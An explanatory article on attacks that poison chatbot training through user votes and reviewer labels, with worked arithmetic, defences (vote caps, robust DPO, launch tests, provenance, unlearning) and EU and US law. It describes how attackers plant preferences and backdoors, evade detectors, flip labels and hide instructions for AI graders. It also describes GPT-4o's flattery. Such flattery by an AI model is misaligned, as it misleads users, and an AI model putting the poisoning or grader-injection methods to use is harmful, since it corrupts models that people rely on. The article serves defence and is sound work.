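There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker changing a commercial chatbot's weights through votes or reviewers' grades. Tay, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot, comes closest, but it is unclear whether it learned anything from its users. The lack of cases is mildly reassuring, since millions of people have had access to feedback buttons for years and some must have tried to abuse them. But a successful attack would be hard to spot. For the public to learn of one, the company would have to notice a small change in the model's answers on a narrow subject, suspect an attack, trace it to particular accounts and decide to disclose it.

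Hillel and colleagues say they contacted the major providers, but they could not examine the safeguards those companies use. Outsiders can hardly test the attack on a production model, because a successful test would tamper with a product that other people rely on. The companies' own staff could vote for a harmless quirk from ordinary accounts, such as a preference for one spelling of a name, and check whether it appeared in the next version. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published such a test.

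## Technical safeguards along the loop

A company can act against bad feedback when votes arrive, during training, at release, and after it discovers a problem. Most of these measures also cause it to lose some honest feedback.

### Limits on votes and accounts

In the kettle example, 100 hostile votes against 20 honest ones gave the attacker an 83% share. Suppose the shop counts at most five votes per account. One account then gives the attacker

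5 / (5 + 20) = 20%

of the votes. With 20 accounts, the attacker can cast 100 votes again and is back at 83%. In general, an attacker with k accounts and a cap of c votes each has a share of ck / (ck + h), where h is the number of honest votes. A majority takes more than h/c accounts, which here means five.

The shop would do better to count one vote per account on each product. This wouldn't affect the honest customers, who each voted once, but the attacker would need 21 accounts for a majority.

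A cap's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to get another account. The shop could ask for a confirmed phone number, ignore votes from new accounts, or count a vote about a product only if the account has bought it. If the kettle costs $40, the last rule makes 21 accounts cost $840, though the attacker could return the kettles for a refund. The rule also excludes votes from customers who asked about the kettle, got a bad answer and didn't buy it. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) points out that attackers may take over real users' accounts as well as create fake ones, and a stolen account may have years of genuine purchases.

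Software can also look for votes that seem coordinated, such as a burst from new accounts or a series of near-identical prompts. Suppose 100 of 10,000 votes are hostile, and a detector catches 90% of the hostile votes but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 hostile votes and 99 honest ones. The kettle would be left with 10 hostile votes and about 20 honest ones, so the attacker's share of its votes would fall to 33%. If the detector caught only half of the hostile votes, the share would still be 71%.

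Repeated wording is easy to detect, but attackers can easily avoid it. When Hillel and colleagues mixed several wordings of their attack prompt, the attack worked about as well as with a single wording on multiple-choice questions, and slightly better on open ones.

### Holding feedback back before training

More than half of the flagged votes in that example are honest, so the shop shouldn't delete them automatically. It can keep rated conversations out of the training set until it has checked them. Waiting helps because some patterns take time to appear. Ten hostile votes a day may look like ordinary complaints on the first day, but after ten days they make up most of the votes on the kettle. Reviewers can then read a sample from every subject where a few accounts cast most of the votes.

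With this delay, a company loses some of the benefit of fresh, on-policy data. Cursor could not hold feedback for ten days and still train on fresh data every five hours. It would have to rely on automatic checks or use the held feedback later.

Paid reviewers need limits too, but the number of labels they submit is a poor basis for setting them. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) calculates the smallest number of labels an attacker has to reverse to give a reward model a chosen set of preferences. The reward models it studies reduce each answer to a list of numbers, called features, and learn a weight for each feature. Different sets of reversed labels can have the same combined effect on those weights. If there are many more comparisons than features, the attacker has many such sets to choose from and can pick the smallest.

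A company could use the same mathematics to estimate how far a given number of untrusted labels could move its reward model. If the model's features are fixed, a richer set of features either increases the number of labels an attacker must reverse or leaves it unchanged. The guarantee is weaker if training also changes the features, as it often does in practice. Kusaka and colleagues also note that existing defences against reversed labels offered limited protection in earlier experiments.

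Another approach is to look inside the reward model. *SAFER* (2025) does this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. It uses these features to find the comparisons that most affect the reward model's judgements about safety, so that a team can remove or correct suspicious ones. An attacker can use the same tool to choose which labels to change, as *SAFER* also demonstrates.

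### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Some wrong labels will get through. If they are random, a company can correct for them during training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every comparison has the same probability e, below one half, of naming the wrong winner. Let L(w, l) be the ordinary DPO loss when the data names w as the winner and l as the loser. Robust DPO replaces it with

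[(1 − e) · L(w, l) − e · L(l, w)] / (1 − 2e)

To see why this works, suppose people really prefer A to B. The data says so with probability 1 − e and says the opposite with probability e. Averaged over both cases, the L(B, A) terms cancel, which leaves

[(1 − e)² − e²] · L(A, B) / (1 − 2e) = L(A, B)

because (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e. On average, the corrected loss is the same as the ordinary loss on clean data. But the noise has a price. Under the paper's assumptions, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean data to be equally accurate, which is 1.6 times at an error rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%.

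Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, each with a 40% chance of being reversed. Another model scored how positive the reviews were. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as with clean data, and 0.88 with ordinary DPO.

An attacker doesn't make random errors, though. On a subject where a share q of the votes favours one answer, robust DPO in effect trains on a corrected share of

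(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 70% of customers prefer an answer and 10% of votes are random mistakes, the shop observes 66%, and the formula correctly returns 70%. Hostile votes make up 83% of the votes on the kettle. If the honest customers all voted the other way, the same correction raises the attacker's share to 92%, or to 133% at an assumed error rate of 30%. When the corrected share exceeds 100%, which no real share can, the loss keeps falling the further the model moves in the attacker's direction.

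*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) shows how large this problem can be. It used 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts and reversed 30% of them in three ways. The first attack picked comparisons at random, the second picked those whose reversal could change training the most, and the third picked those that would pull the model towards a chosen target. The table shows the KL divergence of each model from one trained on clean labels with ordinary DPO, where zero means no difference.

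| Training method | No attack | Random | Largest effect | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with a penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Wasserstein DPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Robust DPO did best against random errors and worst against the targeted attack, even though the researchers had given it the true error rate.

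Trimming, one of the new defences in this paper, drops the comparisons that could do the most damage if their labels were reversed. In the simple models the paper used, reversing a label changes the direction of training by a fixed amount that depends on how different the two answers are, so the defender can calculate this amount without knowing which labels are false. Trimming worked very well when the attacker had reversed exactly the comparisons it removed. However, it removed only 42% of the comparisons reversed by the targeted attack, so most of the false labels stayed in while many honest ones were lost. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting weights helped a good deal.

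None of the attacks had much effect on Wasserstein DPO, a method designed for preferences that differ between groups or change over time. But the model it produced was almost as far from the clean model without an attack as with one. A company using it would be accepting a permanent change in its model to protect against an attack that may never happen.

These results don't show which method a chatbot company should choose. The models learned only 384 weights on top of a fixed representation of the text, and the researchers describe reversing 30% of labels as a severe stress test. When they reversed fewer, the side effects of their defences could outweigh the damage from the attack. But *SAFER* cites earlier work in which attackers who chose labels carefully had to reverse only 0.3% of them.

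Newer methods estimate how reliable each comparison is instead of assuming one error rate for all of them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on a language model by reversing some of the training labels at random. It compared each resulting model with one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. Models trained by ordinary DPO won 45.9% of these comparisons when 10% of labels were reversed and 34.5% when 30% were, while those trained by the new method won between 53% and 55% at every error rate tested. Because the errors were random, the results are weak evidence of how the method would handle an attacker who concentrates on one subject.

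The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) ignores a comparison if it estimates a 50% chance that the label is wrong. Above 50%, it can train the model toward the opposite preference, which could turn a mistaken click into useful data. But if hostile votes outnumber honest ones, the method might estimate that the honest votes are wrong and reverse them.

*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for systems that keep collecting feedback as they learn. It proves that the defence withstands any attacker whose total effort stays within a fixed limit, and checks the proof in simulations. To know whether the guarantee applied, a company would have to estimate how much effort an attacker might be willing to make.

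### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Training software usually does this by capping each example's influence on the weights and adding random noise. Under the strictest version, if the privacy budget is 0.1 per record, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of exp(0.1), or about 1.1.

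The factors multiply when an attacker adds several records. Suppose that, without an attack, there is one chance in 1,000 that training produces a model that favours the kettle:

| Hostile records | Maximum factor | Bound on the chance of a biased model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | exp(0.1) ≈ 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | exp(1) ≈ 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 100 | exp(10) ≈ 22,000 | None, since the result exceeds 100% |

In the last row, the guarantee no longer rules out a successful attack with 100 votes, though the attack could still fail. The shop could treat all of an account's votes as a single record, which would restore the 1.1 limit for an attacker with one account. The last row would still apply to an attacker with 100 accounts.

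The noise also makes it harder to learn from small groups, such as the 20 honest customers who voted on the kettle. Differential privacy is therefore better suited to its original purpose of stopping a model from revealing one person's message. It protects against a few hostile records, but a company can't count on it to stop a large attack.

### Several reward models, capped votes and AI graders

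A company can train several reward models on different parts of the data and distrust scores when the models disagree. Suppose the shop randomly divides its customers' accounts into five groups, trains a reward model on each group's votes, and uses the middle score. If all the hostile votes come from one account, they affect only one model, so the middle score should hardly change. If they come from 20 accounts with five votes each, every group gets about 20 hostile votes and four honest ones. All five models then learn the same bias, and their agreement can make the biased scores look reliable.

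Honest feedback can cause the same problem if most voters in every group enjoy flattery, because all five reward models will then score it highly. Such an ensemble is probably more useful against reward hacking, because separately trained models are more likely to give different scores to strange answers that none of them was trained on.

The shop can also cap how much user votes can raise or lower an answer's total score. With a cap of 0.1 in each direction, votes can change the gap between two answers by at most 0.2, so no number of hostile votes could overturn a lead of 0.3 on quality. But if two kettle recommendations are equally good, the votes decide between them. By the formula in the first section, with β = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about seven. The shop would have to reconsider the cap whenever it changed the other rewards, because weakening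 the main reward gives votes more influence, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

A company can also have an AI grader judge the answers instead of relying on users' votes. Attackers then have no vote to cast, but the grader has its own biases. AI graders tend to favour longer answers, and their choice can depend on which answer they read first. The company can correct for the order effect by having the grader judge each pair in both orders. Length is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. An attacker may also hide instructions to the grader in a conversation, so the company has to make sure the grader treats the conversation only as material to judge.

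AI graders work best when their instructions specify exactly what to look for. Hillel and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether a model's answers contained false claims that the researchers had planted. After they refined its instructions, its verdicts matched human judgement in every case they reviewed. The researchers could tell GPT-4o which claims were false because they had invented them, but a company under attack wouldn't know which claims to list.

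When a program checks answers to assign rewards, training doesn't rely on votes or opinions, but it still depends on who supplies the answers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* cites an attack on this kind of training in a setting where untrusted computers on a network wrote some of the answers. A company can block that route by generating all the answers on its own machines.

### What a launch gate has to test

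General benchmarks are good for detecting an overall drop in a new version's capability, but they can miss a planted preference, which may affect only one subject in thousands. Suppose a model scores 80% on a 1,000-question test with one question about kettles. Getting that question wrong would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points.

A poisoned model can even score better than before. In one experiment by Hillel and colleagues, a model's score on a short general knowledge test rose by about two percentage points after they planted false financial news. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* also found that two models trained on poisoned preferences still improved on the benchmark used to judge the training data. A team that chose its data by benchmark results might therefore have kept the poisoned set.

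A launch gate needs separate tests for the failures that the loop is likely to cause, and it should run them on both the old version and the new one:

| Failure | Possible test | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Ask about the same decision twice, with the user leaning in opposite directions | Flattery that appears only with certain users or late in a conversation |
| Planted facts | Ask open questions about subjects with unusual voting patterns | Subjects that nobody thought to check |
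| Insecure code | Set ordinary programming tasks and scan the answers for known weaknesses | Weaknesses that the scanner doesn't recognise |
| Backdoors | Add rare words from the training data, or future dates, to normal prompts | Triggers that the testers didn't try |

A few hundred questions can be enough to detect an increase in flattery between model versions. If the old version changes its advice to suit the user in 50 of 500 question pairs and the new one in 80, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

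Looking for a planted preference takes many more answers when the shop doesn't know which product is affected. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a model now recommends a brand in 20% of relevant answers instead of 10%, the shop needs about 200 answers from each version. For 5,000 products, that is a million answers per version. At the usual 5% significance level, the shop would also get around 250 false alarms. It makes more sense to start with the products on which a few accounts cast most of the votes. The shop can find these only if it has kept the voting records.

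The format of test questions also affects the results. In Hillel and colleagues' study, the false claims showed up mostly in multiple-choice answers, so a company that tested only with that format would overestimate the harm to its users. For insecure code, the researchers could also search the answers for the line that switched off the security check, which is cheaper and more reliable than asking a grader whether the code looks safe.

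Tests make little difference if a bad result can't stop a launch. Before the GPT-4o incident, the safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress, though it has since promised to let such problems block a launch. The shop should therefore decide beforehand how large an increase in flattery would stop a release. Otherwise, staff who want to launch can argue that the increase is small compared with the gain in customer satisfaction.

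### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Some faults appear only when real customers use the model, so releasing a new version to a few of them first limits the damage. If the shop gives the new version to 1% of customers for a day, it will handle about 1,400 conversations. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 should appear about 14 times, but a fault that affects one in 10,000 will probably not appear.

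The shop also learns little about satisfaction from the trial. If 2% of customers vote, it gets 28 votes, and with approval around 75%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. A longer trial would give more precise figures, but it would expose more customers to any fault and would still be a poor way to find a problem with a single product.

A company therefore needs to watch more than votes, especially measures that the training doesn't reward, such as the editing rate that Jackson and colleagues monitored for Composer. The shop could track the share of owed refunds that it paid and how often the assistant recommended each brand. A sudden rise in recommendations for one kettle would be worth investigating even if customers seemed happy, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as a sale.

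If something goes wrong, the shop can go back to the previous version. It should store the old weights together with the system prompt and search settings used with them, because old weights may behave differently with new instructions. A full rollback can take a day, as it did with GPT-4o, so the shop also needs a quicker stopgap, such as a change to the system prompt.

Rollback is harder for a company that releases new versions frequently. At one version every five hours, an attack that goes unnoticed for three weeks could have affected about 100 versions. Returning to the last clean version would discard three weeks of genuine improvements. The hostile votes would also still be in the training data, so the next round of training could bring the problem back.

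### Finding and removing bad examples

To remove those votes, the company needs a provenance record, which says where each training example came from and which models learned from it. For one vote on the kettle, the record might contain:

- a code for the account, and one for any reviewer who graded the conversation
- the model version that wrote the answer, and the version of the grading guide
- the filters that the example passed, and any changes they made
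- every reward model, AI grader and released model that trained on it

The last item matters because bad data can affect a model indirectly. Suppose the shop trained a reward model on the hostile votes and then used it to score a million new answers. Deleting the 100 votes from the log would not change those scores. The shop would have to retrain the reward model, score the answers again and retrain the assistant.

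Provenance also conflicts with privacy. If the shop cuts every link between a conversation and an account before training, it can't later find all the examples from a fraudulent account. It could replace each account name with a random code and keep the list matching codes to names in a separate system that few people can access. This makes an investigation possible, but someone inside the company can still identify the customer.

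The most reliable remedy for bad training examples is to remove them and retrain from a version of the model that never learned from them, but this works only if the company finds nearly all of them. In experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* with 1% of the training data manipulated, removing 80% of the manipulated examples and retraining did not undo the harm. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the unidentified examples teach the new model the same behaviour again.

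This fits the evidence that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share of the data. If an attacker planted 1,000 examples and the company found 800, the remaining 200 would match the number Hillel and colleagues used in their main experiments. So when a company finds one fraudulent account, it should look for others that voted on the same subjects before it spends money on retraining.

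A company can also trace bad behaviour back to the training examples behind it. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* describes a method that estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular wrong output. The method then alters the input slightly and looks for training examples whose estimated contribution drops sharply, which is a sign of poisoning. Removing those examples and retraining undid three kinds of attack on image models. The method might help a company that knows which answer is wrong but not which accounts caused it, although success with images doesn't show it would work for a chatbot trained on votes.

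### The limits of machine unlearning

Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of chosen examples from a finished model. These methods, called machine unlearning, have had mixed results at best.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. Each method had an ideal starting point, an exact list of the poisoned training examples. One attack taught a language model to misjudge the sentiment of any text that contained a trigger word, such as "Disney". No method could undo every type of attack, and success on one task didn't guarantee success on another. Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that the methods offered limited benefit over retraining, even with a relatively large computing budget.

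*MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied with the type of attack and its setting. In one test on an image classifier, a method handled 2,500 mislabelled examples but failed to preserve the model's accuracy with 5,000.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed one kind of backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated examples. The method weakens the parts of a model that are unusually important for the known bad examples, which can also suppress what the model learned from similar examples that nobody has found. It can also damage useful abilities, but Schoepf and Foster built an improved version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

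A feedback loop also makes a repair harder to maintain, because the company keeps training the model afterwards. Łucki et al. (2025), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, found that fine-tuning a model on ten unrelated examples could restore most of the hazardous abilities that a leading unlearning method seemed to have removed. They studied dangerous knowledge, not planted preferences, so the effect may differ. Still, a company that used unlearning to remove a bias towards one kettle should test for that bias again after every later update.

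Deleting training data can trigger an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, an attacker adds two sets of examples to the training data. One set would cause a particular error, and the other hides its effect, so the trained model looks normal. The attacker then asks the company to delete the second set. When the company removes those examples and updates the model, the error appears. The researchers demonstrated this only on image classifiers, but a company that lets users withdraw their conversations from training gives an attacker the same kind of control over what stays in. Such a company therefore needs to run its launch tests after removing data as well as after adding it.

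## Laws, standards and accountability

No law yet requires most companies to adopt these safeguards. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require protection against feedback loops and data poisoning, but only in systems it classes as high-risk, and not before December 2027. Data-protection law already applies to chatbots and limits which conversations a company may use and for how long.

### What the AI Act requires of high-risk systems

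High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. Some safety-related parts of products such as medical devices also count. An assistant that ranks job applicants is high-risk, unlike one that answers questions about refunds.

Suppose recruiters use a ranking assistant that learns from their approvals. There are 500 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups, and the recruiters have time to look at 100 people. The first version shows them 70 from group A and 30 from group B. The recruiters are fair, and approve half of the people they see in each group:

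group A: 70 × 0.5 = 35 approvals

group B: 30 × 0.5 = 15 approvals

If the next version is trained only on the approvals, 70% of its good examples will come from group A, even though the recruiters never preferred that group.

Article 15 of the Act, as published by the Council of the European Union in 2024, addresses this problem in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The Act sets no numerical limit on the remaining bias. The developer of the ranking assistant could compare approval rates, which are 50% in both groups, instead of counting approvals. It could also show recruiters some randomly chosen applicants.

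The Act is less clear about when a system "continues to learn". *Recital 128*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, describes this as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. Cursor's five-hour cycle comes close, although each new version is tested before it reaches users. A company that collects approvals for three months and then releases a tested update could argue that its product doesn't learn after sale. Article 10 closes much of this gap by requiring providers to examine the training data of any high-risk system for harmful bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. Both duties remain in *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, a copy of these articles as amended in July 2026.

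Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It doesn't prescribe specific measures, so a provider could choose among vote caps, delays and the other safeguards. The same paragraph refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", which fits a hacker better than a customer who votes dishonestly from a real account or a reviewer on the company's payroll, but a cautious provider would plan for all three.

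To find a bias, a company may need data on people's ethnicity, religion or health, which EU law tightly restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extended a narrow permission to use such data from providers of high-risk systems to other developers and to organisations that use AI. The permission does not require anyone to check for bias. A chatbot company could now check whether one ethnic group's votes dominate its training data, if it had reason to fear unlawful discrimination and synthetic or anonymous data would not suffice. It could not share the data with an outside firm and would have to delete it after correcting the bias. The deletion requirement suits a single correction better than a feedback loop, where the next batch of votes can bring the bias back.

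### Logs, oversight and monitoring

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace what happened and notice risks. The provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work, must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26). Data-protection law can override this minimum. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years.

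Six months is short compared with the life of a model. If the ranking assistant was trained on approvals logged in January and stayed in use until December, its provider could delete the January logs in July, while those approvals were still influencing who got an interview. These articles also don't require a provenance record linking every vote to the model versions trained on it. Article 10 covers the origin of training data in general terms, and the company has to decide how much detail to trace.

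Article 14 covers human oversight of a system in use, not the human review of chats for training. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output.

Automation bias can get into the training data as well. Suppose the ranking assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the recruiters catch half of the wrong ones. The other 50 go into the log as approved by a human. They make up about 5% of the 950 approvals, and training on them teaches the next version to repeat the mistakes.

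Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as people use it. One reason, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is that some systems continue to learn, and monitoring helps providers deal with new risks sooner. Votes would be a poor basis for this monitoring. With the ranking assistant, for example, recruiters can rate the rankings, but applicants whom it wrongly put at the bottom aren't given a way to do so.

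The European Commission was supposed to set a compulsory template for monitoring plans. Under the 2026 amendments, it will instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. A provider that hasn't kept a working earlier version would have few good ways to comply.

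### When a retrained model needs a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a substantial modification, which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Recital 128, changes in a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined and assessed them in advance.

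The provider of the ranking assistant could therefore state in its original assessment that it would retrain the system monthly on recruiters' approvals. It might also promise to block any version that showed recruiters noticeably fewer qualified applicants from either group. A version that stayed within the plan would not need a new assessment. If the company later added recruiters' private messages to the training data, it would have to work out whether this affected compliance. If it began to sell the assistant as a tool for choosing whom to dismiss, the change of purpose would require a new assessment.

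A plan for changing an AI system after deployment has to be fairly specific to be useful. "The system will improve with use" could describe almost any change, including a harmful one. Article 9 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand.

A customer that substantially modifies a system it has bought by retraining it can also take on the provider's legal duties. The original developer must then cooperate, which since the 2026 amendments explicitly includes telling the customer about known failures and giving it access for testing, where relevant.

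### Where general chatbots stand

Asking ChatGPT for career advice does not make it a high-risk system. The law's articles on logs, oversight, monitoring and feedback loops don't apply to it or to the shop's assistant, so they don't cover products with some of the largest feedback loops.

A general chatbot can become high-risk if a company gives it a new purpose, such as ranking applicants. That company then becomes the provider, and the chatbot's developer has to help it comply, unless the developer has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough to avoid this duty.

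Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, must document how they trained a model and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's July 2025 template for this summary has an entry for data from users' interactions. The summary therefore shows whether a company trained on its users' prompts, but not how much weight it gave their votes. Further rules on testing, security and serious incidents apply to the most powerful models.

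The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems when the system and its underlying general-purpose model come from the same company or group, which would include ChatGPT. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the office can order the company to retain any data needed to assess compliance. In principle, a chatbot company could have to keep records it had promised to delete, as OpenAI did in the New York Times case.

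| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The general start date, including the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as employment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due in August 2026 and August 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Apart from those for public authorities, systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether monthly retraining changes a system's design or only its weights. The exemption gives providers an incentive to argue that retraining changes only the weights, and perhaps to delay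 a redesign that would make the system safer.

### The right to train on a conversation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in chats, whatever the chatbot's risk class. A company needs a legal basis to train on this data. It can ask users for consent or rely on its legitimate interests, which don't require consent but must outweigh the intrusion on users' privacy.

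The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how to apply this in Opinion 28/2024. The shop would first have to name a lawful interest, such as answering refund questions correctly. It would then have to show that it needed the personal data because conversations without names and addresses would not work nearly as well. Finally, it would have to weigh its interest against customers' rights and reasonable expectations. A customer might expect the shop to check whether its assistant quoted the right refund date, but not expect a contractor to read about their divorce when they had mentioned it only to explain a change of address.

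An opt-out that customers can use before training begins counts in the company's favour. Companies need a further justification, often explicit consent, to use messages about health, religion or someone's sex life, which the opinion does not address. This requirement is awkward for chatbot companies because they can't know in advance which users will mention an illness.

Italy's privacy regulator decided in December 2024 that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis. It fined the company €15 million, €9 million of it for this violation, and ordered a six-month public information campaign on television and radio, as Constantin reported. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The decision reflects one regulator's reading of the law at the time and does not bind other regulators or the courts.

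### What users must learn about reviewers

If a company shares people's data, it must also tell them who will receive it. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this duty in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The SRB, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the people who had written them. The agency argued that Deloitte could not identify anyone.

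The court held that the duty to inform arises when an organisation collects the data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify people. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had to tell users about its reviewers when it collected their chats, even if no contractor could tell who wrote them. The argument is persuasive, but the case concerned a parallel law for EU institutions. Both laws also allow an organisation to name categories of recipients, so OpenAI might argue that "service providers" is enough. A regulator or court would have to decide whether that phrase is clear to someone who thinks only software reads the chat.

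The ruling may help the contractors more than OpenAI. The court accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. But chats often contain clues to the writer's identity, so a reviewer could still hold personal data even after OpenAI removes the account name.

### Erasure after training

Users can ask a company to erase their personal data, and in many cases it must comply. Erasing a stored chat is fairly simple, but whether the duty extends to a trained model depends on whether the weights still contain personal data.

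Under the Board's opinion, a developer can treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, either directly or through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering the means that someone might reasonably use. The choice of training method can therefore have legal consequences. In experiments by Pappu and colleagues, using chats only to train a reward model leaked far less than fine-tuning on them directly. A developer that used chats only in this way would have a stronger claim that its model is anonymous, but would need broader tests than those experiments to prove it.

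If a company has trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can impose a fine, restrict the use of the data, or order the company to erase part or all of the dataset, or even the model itself. If the company has since made the model truly anonymous, the European Data Protection Board considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's use. Machine unlearning is too unreliable to guarantee anonymity. A filter that blocks a phone number in the output hides it from users but does not remove memorised data from the model's weights.

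### Keeping evidence without keeping every chat

A company needs old records to trace an attack or answer a regulator, but privacy law requires it to delete personal data that it no longer needs. The shop can reduce this conflict by splitting each record into parts and setting a different limit for each. The periods below are invented:

| Store | Contents | Who can open it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
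| Conversations | Full text and account name | Support staff | 30 days |
| Training data | Text without identifying details, under a random code | Training team and reviewers | 12 months |
| Audit record | Code, vote, product, filters passed, and the model versions that trained on it | Security team and auditors | 3 years |
| Key | List that matches codes to accounts | Two named people, acting together | 6 months |

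Suppose a customer deletes a chat in which they gave a thumbs-down to an answer about a kettle. The shop removes the text from the first two data stores. The audit record still shows a March vote on the kettle under code 7731 and that version 12 was trained on that vote. If 100 votes on that kettle come from 20 codes, the security team can see the pattern without reading any messages. For six months, the team can also find the accounts behind the codes.

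Without the text, the shop can no longer check whether the complaints were justified. Once it has deleted the key, it can still leave out votes from those 20 codes in the next training run, but it can't tell whether the same people have opened new accounts.

The audit record also remains personal data as long as the shop can match codes to accounts, so the shop needs a reason to keep it after a deletion request. The GDPR makes exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. The provider of a high-risk system can cite its duty to keep logs, but the shop has no such duty for its refund assistant, so it would have to argue separately that it needs the record for security. Deleting the key may not make the record anonymous, because a list of forty products that one person bought can identify them.

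A court can override a company's data retention schedule, as the preservation order against OpenAI showed. Short retention periods limit how much data the company holds when such an order arrives. But a company that deletes evidence once it expects a lawsuit risks penalties.

### Lawsuits and deletion orders in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so disputes about chats often depend on what a company told its users. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over human review, as Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reported. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent.

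The court has not established any of this. It would also have to agree that the two users can represent everyone else, and no ruling had become public by early December 2026. OpenAI can point to its help pages, which say that service providers may have access to chats. The plaintiffs can reply that few people would have noticed this, and the reviewer who spoke to Cox also thought so.

Plaintiffs filed another proposed class action in California on 13 October 2026. It accuses OpenAI of taking sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and training its models on it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. The next day, eight state attorneys general announced their own lawsuits against OpenAI, with accusations that often resembled earlier ones against Meta, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up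 at OpenAI* (2026).

A company that trains models on data it should not have kept may have to delete the models as well as the data. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, settled a case against the photo app Everalbum. The app had used customers' photos to develop face recognition and had kept photos from deactivated accounts. Everalbum had to delete those kept photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. A year later, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

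A 2023 case against Amazon was closer to a feedback loop because the company had used recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa, to improve its speech recognition. The government accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings for too long and failing to delete all the data when parents asked. Amazon paid $25 million and accepted a ban on creating or improving products with voice data that people had asked it to delete.

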